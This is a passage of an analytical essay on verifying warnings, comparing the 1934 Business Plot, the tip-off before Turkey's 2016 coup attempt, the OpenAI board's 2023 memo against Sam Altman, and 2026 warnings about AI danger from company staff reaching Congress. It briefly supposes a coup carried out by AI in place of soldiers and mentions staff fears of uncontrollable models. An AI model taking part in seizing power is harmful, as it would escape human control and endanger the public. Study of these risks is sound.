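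The committee was reasonable not to accuse Davis of plotting on the basis of hearsay, but it had less reason to treat hearsay as a ground for not questioning people. A private interview or a request for records would have harmed Davis very little, and it was the only way to learn whether MacGuire had been in touch with such men or had taken their names from the newspapers. Silently cutting the names also did harm, because it let later readers suspect that the committee was protecting the rich. The committee could have printed the names with a plain note that they rested on MacGuire's word, although newspapers might well have dropped the note.

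In its final report, in February 1935, the committee said that such attempts "were discussed, were planned", and might have gone ahead when the financial backers thought it expedient. It said it had verified Butler's relevant statements except for the direct proposal to create the organisation, which it considered corroborated by MacGuire's letters to Clark. But in the letters quoted in the committee's November statement, MacGuire admires French veterans and reports on fascists in Holland without proposing anything for America. Nobody was prosecuted.

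Most newspapers had laughed at the story from the beginning. The Auckland Star's *Fascist Coup* (1934) reported that everyone Butler named denied it, and that most called it too laughable to discuss. Historians have disagreed about it since. In *The Plot to Seize the White House*, Archer (1973) argued that the conspiracy was real, that its members may have been too important to prosecute, and that a press hostile to Roosevelt buried the story. Arthur Schlesinger Jr. accepted that MacGuire had some wild scheme in mind but thought it was far from execution and no great danger to the republic. Butler's biographer Hans Schmidt saw little reason to doubt Butler's honesty, but found MacGuire too minor and slippery a figure to prove so large a plot. Robert Burk suspected that a few financiers really had been peddling influence and that Butler's accusations suited his own causes.

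Archer relied heavily on Butler's integrity, which is the least disputed part of the case, but Butler could have accurately reported a salesman's boasts that were themselves false. Schlesinger and Schmidt's view fits the records better. A plan for half a million men ought to have left some trace of a recruited unit, a store of weapons or a second organiser, and nobody has produced evidence of any of these.

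### The afternoon of 15 July 2016

Turkey's government blames the 2016 coup attempt on followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher who lived in the United States and denied ordering it. Almost every account of the day comes from an interested party. Prosecutors and pro-government newspapers supply most of the official version, and several of its most persistent critics are exiled journalists close to Gülen's movement.

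The informant was a helicopter pilot known publicly as Major O.K. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *New details on tipoff to MİT on July 15*, he told a prosecutor that his unit had called him back from holiday for a night flight. A fellow officer, Major Deniz Aldemir, then told him that Aldemir would fetch Hakan Fidan, the head of the intelligence service (MİT), by helicopter, and that "there will be bloodshed". O.K. went to MİT's headquarters in Ankara.

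Fidan passed the warning to General Yaşar Güler, the deputy chief of the General Staff, who told his superior, General Hulusi Akar. General Salih Zeki Çolak, the commander of the land forces, was working with Akar and took notes. The times below come from witness statements reported by Hürriyet Daily News, the indictment described in Uludağ's *The enigma of the coup tip-off officer*, and the Turkish Foreign Ministry.

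| Time | Event | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14:20 | O.K. reaches MİT, where two officers soon begin to question him | O.K.'s statement |
| 16:16 | Fidan telephones Güler | Indictment |
| About 16:20 | Güler whispers the news to Akar | Çolak's statement |
| 17:32 | Fidan's deputy visits Güler | Indictment |
| About 18:00 | Fidan joins the generals' meeting | Çolak's statement |
| 18:30 | Akar grounds all military aircraft | Indictment |
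| 18:36 | Çolak begins an inspection | Indictment |
| 19:05 | The order reaches the air force's operations centre | Indictment |
| 21:00 | Plotters overpower Akar in his office | Hürriyet Daily News |
| 21:08 | Çolak leaves the helicopter base; plotters seize him when he gets back to headquarters | Indictment |
| About 22:00 | Shots at General Staff headquarters | Foreign Ministry |
| 23:05 | The prime minister calls it a coup attempt on television | Foreign Ministry |

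MİT spent almost two hours checking O.K.'s report before it told the army. At its headquarters, it had him telephone Aldemir and another pilot. It then fitted him with a hidden microphone and sent him back to his base. He reported that no night flights were scheduled and that he saw nothing unusual.

Akar gave three orders, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Three orders to prevent the coup attempt*, which relies mainly on his written answers to a parliamentary commission. He sent Çolak, with military lawyers and men who could make arrests, to inspect the helicopters, and told him to invent another reason for the visit. He banned military flights throughout Turkey. He also sent the commander of the Ankara garrison to an armoured division to make sure no tank left its base. Akar said that he and Fidan both thought the raid might be part of something larger.

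These were sensible precautions for an unconfirmed report, since they caused little disruption and officers could reverse them by morning. But they depended on the plotters obeying orders. Hürriyet Daily News infers that the serious preparations at the helicopter base began after the visiting generals had left. O.K. then saw helicopters standing ready beside men with weapons and night-vision goggles. He called his contact at MİT, who told him to get out.

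### Where the accounts conflict

Officials and critics disagree about what O.K. warned of. Early news reports said that he spoke only of a plan to kidnap Fidan. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Recently revealed testimony shows MİT informed about coup 7 hours beforehand* quotes a passage from his statement in which he reported the plan to take Fidan and said that he did not know what the other helicopters would do. When the officers asked what it could mean, he answered that it could be a big operation, even a coup. If so, he had heard about the raid and was guessing about the coup, and both accounts of the interview could be accurate. Çolak's notes list three helicopters, a start at 19:00 and the kidnapping, so the concrete details reached the generals through MİT but his guess did not. However, O.K. made his statement on 11 August, when everyone knew how the night had ended, and he may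 have remembered his guess as firmer than it was.

The times also conflict. Güler said Fidan told him the informant arrived when it was "approaching noon", more than two hours before the time O.K. gave. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Security footage confirms major's testimony that he notified MİT of coup attempt* says camera footage supports O.K. The pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah (2017) says the airspace closed at 17:30, an hour earlier than the indictment does. The hour matters because the raid was supposedly due to begin at 19:00 and the air force's operations centre received the ban only at 19:05.

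Nobody has established publicly when President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan learned of the tip. He said in interviews that he first heard of the trouble from his brother-in-law. *Turkey's Failed Coup*, an analysis published soon after the coup attempt, cites a security analyst who said that General Ümit Dündar, the army commander in Istanbul, told the president of the plot and persuaded him to fly to Istanbul instead of Ankara. Both versions can be true, as one man may have brought the first rumour and the other the details. In neither version did Fidan or Akar tell him. Turkish Minute's *Kılıçdaroğlu asks who ordered intelligence, army heads not to testify* (2017) says that Erdoğan accused both men of failing to inform him although they had known for seven hours. A columnist quoted in Sözcü's *15 Temmuz gecesi Hakan Fidan'la yemek yiyen Mehmet Görmez darbeyi böyle öğrenmiş* (2017) said that at about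 ten that night Fidan was at dinner with Turkey's most senior religious official and a Syrian cleric, and had told them of a serious tip.

Fidan's failure to tell the president is hard to justify by the need for secrecy. An official can reasonably keep a doubtful report from people who might be in the plot, but the president was an obvious target of any coup and could have protected himself quietly. A better defence is that at 18:00 Fidan had only one man's report of a raid on Fidan himself, and generals were already checking it. That defence weakened with every hour, particularly after O.K. saw armed men beside the helicopters.

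According to the Turkish Foreign Ministry, the tip caused the plotters to start earlier than they had planned. Al-Monitor's *How they blew the coup* (2016) credits Fidan with dooming the attempt by forcing them to change their plans. Prosecutors put the original start at three in the morning. If that is right, the plotters had to seize bridges and television studios while millions of people were still awake and could come out against them. But the claim that they started early is hard to reconcile with Çolak's notes, in which the helicopters were to fly from 19:00, three hours before the shooting began. Perhaps the early flights were only meant to bring the men and aircraft together. The claim also flatters the officials who make it, because it credits them with defeating a coup they had failed to prevent.

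The harshest critics say that the government staged the attempt. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *15 July Erdogan's Coup* (2017) argues this by citing Fidan's long meetings with senior officers that day and the day before. It also notes that he left military headquarters unhindered shortly before the attack, although the plotters supposedly wanted to seize him. These facts would be about as likely if a hesitant intelligence service was instead checking a tip while the plotters waited for their moment, so they add little support to the theory. The Center also has an obvious interest in clearing Gülen's movement.

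Still, Turkey's authorities have done much to sustain suspicion. The parliamentary commission received written answers from Akar, but Turkish Minute's *Opposition lawmaker asks Turkish parliament to release unpublished report on 2016 coup* (2026) reports that the commission rejected requests to summon Akar, Fidan, Erdoğan and the prime minister. CHP, the main opposition party, counted three versions of the commission's report, of 936, 639 and 1,097 pages. In 2026 the deputy speaker acknowledged that no legally valid final report existed, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey's parliament says 2016 coup inquiry produced no legally valid final report*. O.K. lost his army post after the coup attempt, got it back and then joined MİT. When a prosecutor wanted to hear him as a witness, MİT did not answer.

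### Checking first or acting first

Both warnings came from men the alleged plotters needed. Such warnings might not come if a coup relied on AI instead of soldiers. The two differed most in how much time they left to check them. Butler heard MacGuire's proposal in August and testified in November, so he had time to send French for a second opinion, and the committee could subpoena a bank after he testified. Güler had less than three hours between Fidan's call and when the helicopters were supposed to fly.

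Time changes the right order of steps even when the evidence is equally strong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plot is 50% likely to be real, that stopping it prevents a loss of 1,000, and that grounding the aircraft costs 50 if there is no plot. Grounding them at once has an expected cost of 0.5 × 50, or 25. If the plotters have a 2% chance of striking while the official investigates, waiting has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000, or 10, and she should investigate first. If they have a 50% chance of striking, waiting costs 250. She should then ground the aircraft and investigate afterwards. (This assumes that the investigation would settle the question and that the grounding would work, and in Ankara it did not fully work.)

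So the committee was right to collect bank records before anyone took drastic action, and Akar was right to ban flights on a single report. It is harder to say whether he should have gone further, for instance by arresting the officers O.K. had named. MİT had Aldemir's name by the afternoon. Questioning him for an evening would have been a minor step, unlike arresting him on one man's word, and he was the only known person who could say what the other helicopters were for.

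### When the check warns the accused

French's visit worked because MacGuire wanted something from Butler. MacGuire telephoned Butler to ask whether the reporter was reputable, Butler vouched for him, and MacGuire talked freely to French, believing he was a go-between. A check is unlikely to alarm a suspect if it seems to advance his own goal. French then lost this advantage by publishing his story before the committee had heard any of the witnesses, so MacGuire learned of the accusation before he testified. MacGuire later failed to produce a book in which he said he had recorded the money, though there is no way to know whether the article influenced this.

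The pretext was weaker in Ankara. By O.K.'s account, when he telephoned Aldemir from MİT, Aldemir said, "Force commander will be here, you should also be here." If Aldemir meant Çolak, the plotters knew about the inspection. But O.K. seems to have made the call before Akar ordered the visit, so either he gave the wrong time for the call or Aldemir meant something else. Even without a leak, any plotter at the base would have realized that someone was suspicious when the commander of the land forces arrived unannounced with lawyers.

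A clean inspection is also much weaker evidence against a plot if the people inspected knew about it beforehand. Suppose a surprise visit would find nothing suspicious 95% of the time if there were no plot, and 10% of the time if there were one. A clean result would then lower an even chance of a plot to about 10%. If the plotters have warning and can hide everything 70% of the time, the same result lowers it only to about 42%. Generals who learn on Friday evening that the hangars are quiet should therefore keep the precautions in place and leave someone to watch. Çolak left the base at 21:08, and the garrison commander, who had also come there, left 28 minutes later.

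Alarming plotters can sometimes help, because they may give up, or they may rush and fail, as officials say these plotters did. But Daily Sabah reports 249 dead and more than 2,100 wounded, and nobody can tell whether the plotters would have cancelled the coup or only postponed it if the army had shown its suspicions more openly at 18:00. Before deliberately alarming a suspected group, an official should secure whatever the group would rush to seize, such as the headquarters and the commanders it serves under.

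### Choosing whom to tell

An official who seeks help with a report of a coup may ask one of the plotters. In the Ankara case, Çolak inspected the command that included the Army Aviation Academy, whose commander was later among the 155 suspects in the indictment. Prosecutors also accused Akar's aide-de-camp of taking part in the attempt. In the Washington case, only MacGuire's word implicated the army's chief of staff and former leaders of the Legion. Butler took his story to a reporter, to Congress and, according to the New England Historical Society, to the FBI's J. Edgar Hoover. None of them belonged to the organisations that MacGuire claimed were backing him.

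Telling more people makes a leak more likely. If each senior officer has a 5% chance of being in the plot, the chance that at least one plotter hears the report is 23% when the official tells five officers and 40% when she tells ten. But if she tells only one, there is a 5% chance that he is a plotter and can prevent any response by doing nothing. If she tells two separately, the chance that both are plotters is 0.25%, provided that their loyalties are independent. They often aren't, because conspirators promote their friends, so the second person should come from a different service.

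The target of a plot is the safest person to approach, since plotters rarely target their own members. In Ankara the kidnapping target was Fidan, who already knew, and the next people to approach were the president and the prime minister. People outside the chain of command can't give orders to soldiers, but they can still help by noticing when orders have no effect. Akar's flight ban took 35 minutes to get from one operations centre to another. The delay may have an innocent explanation, but a second person told to confirm that the ban had arrived would have noticed it.

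A recipient can make some of these choices before any tip arrives. Proto Thema's *Former Turkish Chief of Staff Özel informed of coup attempt in 2015* (2017) relays an opposition report that Akar's predecessor, Necdet Özel, received a 14-page paper in 2015 that warned of a possible coup and named officers suspected of belonging to Gülen's movement. Özel ordered an investigation, but apparently nothing came of it. Akar could have used a checked version of that list to decide which commanders to avoid on 15 July. Without checking, the list would have been another second-hand report, and if it was wrong, he might have kept the news from loyal officers who could have helped him.

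## The OpenAI board and the memo against Sam Altman, 2023

When a report accuses the head of an organisation, almost everyone who could check it works for the accused. The independent directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced this problem in the autumn of 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a fellow director, sent them a 52-page memo that accused Sam Altman, the chief executive, of habitual lying. Sutskever had seen some of the alleged conduct himself but had heard about much of it from one other executive. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, and more than 750 employees threatened to leave. Within a week Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had lost their seats.

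Much of the evidence came out in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, who accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Sutskever testified in a deposition on 1 October 2025, and the case went to trial the following spring. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whether Altman was honest. Most of the main witnesses had something at stake. Sutskever had founded a new AI company, but he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

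### How the memo came about

A nonprofit board of six directors controlled OpenAI. Three of them, Altman, Sutskever and company president Greg Brockman, worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the dismissal began when Sutskever came to her with his worries. After several conversations, one of the independent directors, probably D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for screenshots. Sutskever wrote the memo, and a similar one about Brockman, and sent them by disappearing email. He left Altman out because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

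Sutskever wanted the directors to dismiss Altman. He had considered it for at least a year, and had waited until most board members were not obviously Altman's friends. 97.9 WEVE reports that he had also discussed it "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Most of the screenshots came from her, and he could not remember whether all of them did.

Sutskever was therefore a voting board member who made some of the claims himself and relayed many others. Readers of his memo had to work out on each page which he was doing.

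### What he saw, what he had on paper and what he heard

| Claim | Kind of evidence | How it reached the independent directors | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | First-hand, at least for what Altman told Sutskever | From Sutskever | Sutskever repeated it under oath |
| Altman did not tell the board that ChatGPT was coming | First-hand | The directors' own experience | Toner repeated it at the trial |
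| Altman and Brockman exchanged certain text messages | Documented | Screenshot from Murati, through Sutskever | The deposition lawyers did not dispute the screenshot |
| Altman misreported a legal opinion on safety approval | Relayed, with screenshots | Murati to Sutskever | Murati repeated it under oath |
| Altman set Murati and Daniela Amodei, a former colleague, against each other | Relayed | Murati to Sutskever | Murati agreed that he pitted executives against each other |
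| Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran, pushed him out for similar behaviour | Relayed at least twice | Brad Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever | Sutskever never asked Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Relayed | Murati to Sutskever | Sutskever never asked Brockman |

The screenshots were better evidence than the accounts accompanying them, because they showed the words people had used. But Murati had chosen which messages to capture, so a reader could not see the ones she left out.

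The Y Combinator claim had the longest known chain of sources. Lightcap was an OpenAI executive, and if he had heard the claim from somebody else, it reached the directors at fourth hand. The memo mentioned his conversation with Murati, so the directors could have seen how weak the claim was. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has since denied that the firm fired Altman and said it asked him to choose between his two jobs.

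When asked why he had not checked the Stripe story with Brockman, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him and he had fully believed Murati. He gave the same answer about the other people named in the memo. The memo recommended that the directors talk to two of them, the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had.

### The disputed safety approvals

OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal panel separate from the board of directors, reviewed new models before release. One section of the memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, thought about sending a model to this panel. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, relying on the New Yorker, and the lawyers at Sutskever's deposition also called it GPT-4 Turbo.

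Peters's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* describes Murati's version of events, which she gave in recorded testimony. She said Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need the panel's review. She asked Kwon, found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing", and sent the model through the panel to be safe. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

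She heard each man's account directly, so her testimony is good evidence that the accounts differed. It is weaker evidence that Altman lied, because he could have misunderstood Kwon, and only the two of them know what they said to each other. Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest.

Sutskever had no first-hand knowledge of the episode and had not spoken to Kwon. At his deposition he did not know whether the model had gone through the panel, or whether Altman had been for or against it. He said he had thought he knew at the time, but only "through secondhand knowledge". He had learned no new facts that changed his view, but he had learned how important first-hand knowledge was, and he now regarded second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, which is a reason for some caution about this testimony, but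 the admission also reflects badly on his own memo.

The accusation had broadened by the time of the trial. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none, according to Piedmont Exedra. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe, but he was assuming that Molo would prove the facts. If Murati is right that she sent the model through the panel, there was a false statement about the safety check, but the check was not bypassed.

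A real breach of OpenAI's safety process may have occurred in India. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 there among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. A Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey, which lawyers showed to Sutskever at his deposition, gives the fullest account of how the directors found out. Hagey wrote that Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had tested the unreleased model in India without the safety panel's approval. According to her account, neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned the test during a six-hour board meeting, and afterward an OpenAI employee stopped one of the independent directors in a hallway and told them about it.

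If Hagey is right, a model reached users without a required approval, which is more serious than the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. But it is weaker evidence that Altman was dishonest, because Microsoft ran the test, and his silence at the meeting would be damning only if he already knew the test lacked that approval.

Hagey described another incident that bears more directly on Altman's honesty. Altman told the directors that the panel had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. As a director, Toner had heard the claim herself and compared it with the records, so the evidence did not depend on Murati or Sutskever.

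### Too hasty, or right to keep it quiet?

The directors can be criticized for acting in a hurry, largely on material from one person, Murati. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors also spoke to Murati directly, and Toner said those conversations were a significant factor in their decision. This removed Sutskever as an intermediary, but treating the memo and the conversations as separate confirmation would have been circular reporting, because both relied largely on Murati.

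The number of stories could also mislead. Sutskever said that he had wanted to build a picture from "a large number of small pieces of evidence". Suppose, with invented figures, that a memo contains ten stories of deceit from the same executive. She would tell each one with probability 0.8 if her boss habitually deceived people and 0.4 if he did not. If the stories were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 2 multiplied by itself ten times, or 1,024. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that she distrusts him so deeply that she would see deceit in all ten episodes whatever he had done:

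All ten stories if he habitually deceives people: 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.1 = 0.197

All ten stories if he does not: 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 = 0.100

The ratio drops to about 2, the same as for a single story before. Even if the chance of such distrust is only 1%, the ratio is about 12. An eleventh story would add very little if it came from her, but could add a lot if it came from somebody else.

The directors' defence is that they also had evidence from other sources. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes Toner as saying that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it. Robertson and Lopatto report from the trial that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley testified that Altman's behaviour had caused a series of crises and that the directors doubted they could trust what he told them.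 Both women had lost their seats over the affair and had reason to justify themselves, but much of what they described had happened before the memo existed and did not come from Murati.

They also had some reason to fear a leak. Toner said that in October 2023, after she co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic, a rival developer, Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board. Wanting her to leave was not improper in itself, since Sutskever had also supported the idea at one point. But if Altman was willing to mislead directors about a colleague, he might well have done so again to save his job. Winning over just one of the four would have tied the board at three votes each.

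The second reading is stronger on whether the directors had grounds to distrust Altman. A board depends on its chief executive for most of what it knows, and by their own account these directors had caught him misleading them without Murati's help. They would have had a case even without the claims about Y Combinator and Stripe. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that some directors saw the memos as proof that he could not be trusted. The memos gave the directors more reason to investigate, but they did not prove that.

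The need for secrecy is a weaker excuse for how little the directors checked. Asking Kwon or Lightcap would have risked alerting Altman, and officials took the same risk in Ankara. But the directors could have asked Murati how Lightcap knew about Y Combinator, which would not have involved anyone new.

### The staff revolt

On 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. The next day the board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. An example from the memo might have revealed Murati as a source, but without any examples the staff could not judge the decision.

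Murati soon sided with Altman. Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* describes 78 text messages that the two exchanged over 14 hours about how he might return. She was the first to sign the employees' letter, which threatened a mass move to Microsoft and complained about how the board had dismissed him. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and did not realise that "she was the wind". Toner testified that Murati showed no interest in telling her staff about her own part in the decision.

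Murati's change of side does not mean that she had made anything up. She repeated her criticisms under oath in 2026, calling them "completely management related", and also said that OpenAI had been at risk of falling apart. Someone can believe both that a chief executive is deceptive and that dismissing him would wreck the company. But the directors had chosen a successor who would not defend their decision, apparently without finding this out beforehand.

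The 750 signatures are poor evidence about Altman's honesty, because few of the people who signed could have seen the memo, and some signed for reasons other than trust in him. Sutskever signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

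The signatures did show how much harm the dismissal could do. By Sutskever's account, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and Toner answered that this could be consistent with the company's mission. A director who believes this sees less harm in a mistaken dismissal than employees whose jobs and shares depend on the company do, and so needs less evidence to act. Sutskever disagreed with her at that point. He also recalled that the directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, to his dismay. The talks came to nothing, and Altman was reinstated within days.

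### The outside review

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of witnesses and analysed more than 30,000 documents, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Board Reappoints Altman, Adds Three New Directors After Review*. They finished in March 2024.

The findings in OpenAI's own summary support parts of both readings. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The board had moved quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. OODA Loop (2024) reports that Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, said the old board had acted in good faith and had not foreseen some of the instability that followed.

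The summary also attributes the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This can be reconciled with the memo's section on safety approvals if the directors objected mainly to being misled about safety checks and did not think any particular model was dangerous. Murati's description of her complaints and Toner's denial that a technical advance had frightened the board both fit this explanation.

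OpenAI never published the full report. The summary, as 9to5Mac (2024) points out, does not give the reason for the loss of trust, so readers cannot tell which of the memo's claims the lawyers checked or what they concluded about them. The finding that Altman's conduct did not *mandate* removal does not rule out that the board had good reason to dismiss him. The committee that hired the firm also belonged to a board that had come in as part of Altman's return. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of the two directors who led the work, Taylor and Larry Summers, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to assess it.

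### What the directors could have tried first

The board's easiest step was to go back to Murati. They could have asked her for the original messages in full, a signed account of what she had seen herself, and the source of everything else. They could also have asked whether she would defend a dismissal in front of her staff. She might have refused, since she was risking her job and any whistleblower protection was uncertain. But then they would have known that they were about to act on the word of someone who would not support them in public.

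The board could also have asked for the safety panel's records on every model and feature released that year. Toner had already caught one discrepancy by asking for proof. A request covering all releases would have looked like routine oversight, and the records would have shown whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the panel, but not what Kwon had told Altman.

The independent directors could also have hired a law firm before the dismissal. WilmerHale's full review later took about three months, which would have been too long to keep secret, but a few lawyers could have sorted the memo's claims by source within days and identified those that needed a witness.

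If the directors thought Altman would interfere with any inquiry, they could have put him on leave, ordered the company to preserve its records, and then asked Kwon, Lightcap and Altman for their accounts. Their fear of Altman explains why they did not question him before they voted, but not why they dismissed him instead of putting him on leave, which would also have removed his authority over the people who might contradict him.

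Putting Altman on leave might have failed too. The news would have spread within hours, and Microsoft could still have made its offer to the staff. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman had phoned employees after the dismissal to say there had been "an evil coup", and Altman could have made the same calls while on leave. But the employees' letter objected to the process, and the directors could have answered that an inquiry was under way and that Altman would get a hearing. They could also have reinstated him without resigning if the evidence turned out to be weak.

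## Warnings from AI company staff that reached Congress through the press, 2026

In the autumn of 2026, two warnings about AI companies reached members of Congress through the press and social media. Members had fewer ways to check them than OpenAI's directors, who could have questioned the people named in Sutskever's memo. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and posted on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", but he did not point to a particular model or test. On 24 November the news site Axios, citing anonymous sources, reported that many staff at both companies thought their unreleased models were unsafe to release, and described how models had behaved in tests.

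### What Coxon had seen and what he predicted

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, specialised in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code before any training for particular tasks. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he told his managers at Anthropic about his worries and considered a safety job there before he left.

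Coxon was a first-hand source for what people in the AI industry had told him, but only a second-hand source for whatever had frightened them. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays his interview with the Wall Street Journal, reports that colleagues in the industry used words like "crunchtime" and "endgame" for the work on models that can improve themselves. He had also found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. In the posts, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who tried to "sound sensible" in the press expressed fear in private.

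He also told the Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). Three years of pretraining work gave him an informed view of how fast models improve, but this was a prediction, not something he had witnessed. He did not report a planned safety bypass either, and his posts gave officials nothing to look up comparable to the day and test name that the engineer's friend gave the regulator.

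Other staff soon confirmed what Coxon had said about their beliefs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making models do what people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger admitted the company has no plan yet. International Business Times adds that he considered current models a relatively low risk, and that his colleague Samuel Marks said concern tends to increase with seniority. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

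Each of these people described his own views, so their replies are good corroboration that senior staff are afraid. They are much weaker evidence that the fear is justified, because colleagues read the same internal results and influence one another. paddo points out that Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate. The replies also don't show how common the fear is, because colleagues who thought Coxon was wrong had little reason to contradict him in public, and some who agreed may have kept quiet. thezvi claims in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that office culture, and sometimes a lack of permission, discourages current staff from discussing the subject, especially at Anthropic.

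### The attacks on his credibility

Critics pointed out that Coxon had worked at Anthropic only briefly. He wrote that he had spent three years "at both OpenAI and Anthropic", which was true of his combined time at the two companies. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, says he was at Anthropic for four months, which fits Mint's statement that he moved in May. International Business Times says he stayed at OpenAI until July, which would leave at most ten weeks at Anthropic. His short time there is a reason to give less weight to what he said about Anthropic's managers, but it hardly affects his account of OpenAI.

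Others called him a plant. The Washington Post said these critics had "little evidence", and Althouse (2026), in *I’m real and these are my real beliefs*, replied that this meant they had some. More evidence appeared on 24 September, when Pirate Wires, which covers Silicon Valley, reported that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with him. The firm also represents Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI.

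The fullest retelling is RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026). Pirate Wires had an email in which the firm tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September, the day after his posts, and two unnamed people told the outlet that the firm was working with him. The same day, Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, and he answered, "Not at all." He told the Post that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before posting it, though he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it.

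Coxon's answer to the Post is compatible with the email, which was sent the day after the posts, but his answer to Baier conflicts with it if the firm was already acting with his agreement. The email shows only that the firm was trying to arrange an interview. The claim that he was working with the firm depends on two anonymous people, so part of the case against him is a second-hand report. He did not reply when Pirate Wires asked him about it, which counts slightly against him.

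His financial interests make the theory that he was a plant less likely. He left Anthropic before his shares vested and, according to RedState, still holds shares in OpenAI, which would probably lose value if governments slowed AI development. The theory also fits poorly with what he said on NBC's *Meet the Press* on 13 September. Mint's *They want to slow down* reports that he suggested letting the companies regulate themselves while Congress worked on longer-term rules. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a harsher and better-informed critic, described him in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) as a long-time believer in AI doom whose network helped him choose his moment, but conceded that his fear "seems heartfelt".

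A source's motives matter most when listeners cannot check what he says. A committed campaigner, like the friend who had bet against the laboratory's shares, can be sincere and still hear what he expects in an ambiguous remark. The campaigner's claim that executives are afraid therefore deserves less weight.

Coxon argued that companies in a race will compromise on safety, and that only governments or an industry-wide agreement can slow them down. Listeners can check this argument for themselves, and its soundness doesn't depend on who booked his interviews. Motives can still affect which facts an advocate mentions, so listeners have reason to look for what he left out, such as Hubinger's view that current models pose little risk. Asianet Newsable notes that Pirate Wires did not challenge Coxon's claims about AI risk. By the time Pirate Wires published, Hubinger and Marks had described their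 own fears publicly, so Coxon's testimony about private fears mattered less.

A senior Democrat on a congressional committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. It is reasonable to doubt an extreme forecast, but making one is not evidence that Coxon misheard his colleagues.

### What Congress did about Coxon

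Within three days dozens of members of Congress had called for action, most of them Democrats. Their proposals had little in common:

- Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch", a means for people to shut an AI system down.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people.
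- Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI.
- Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session.

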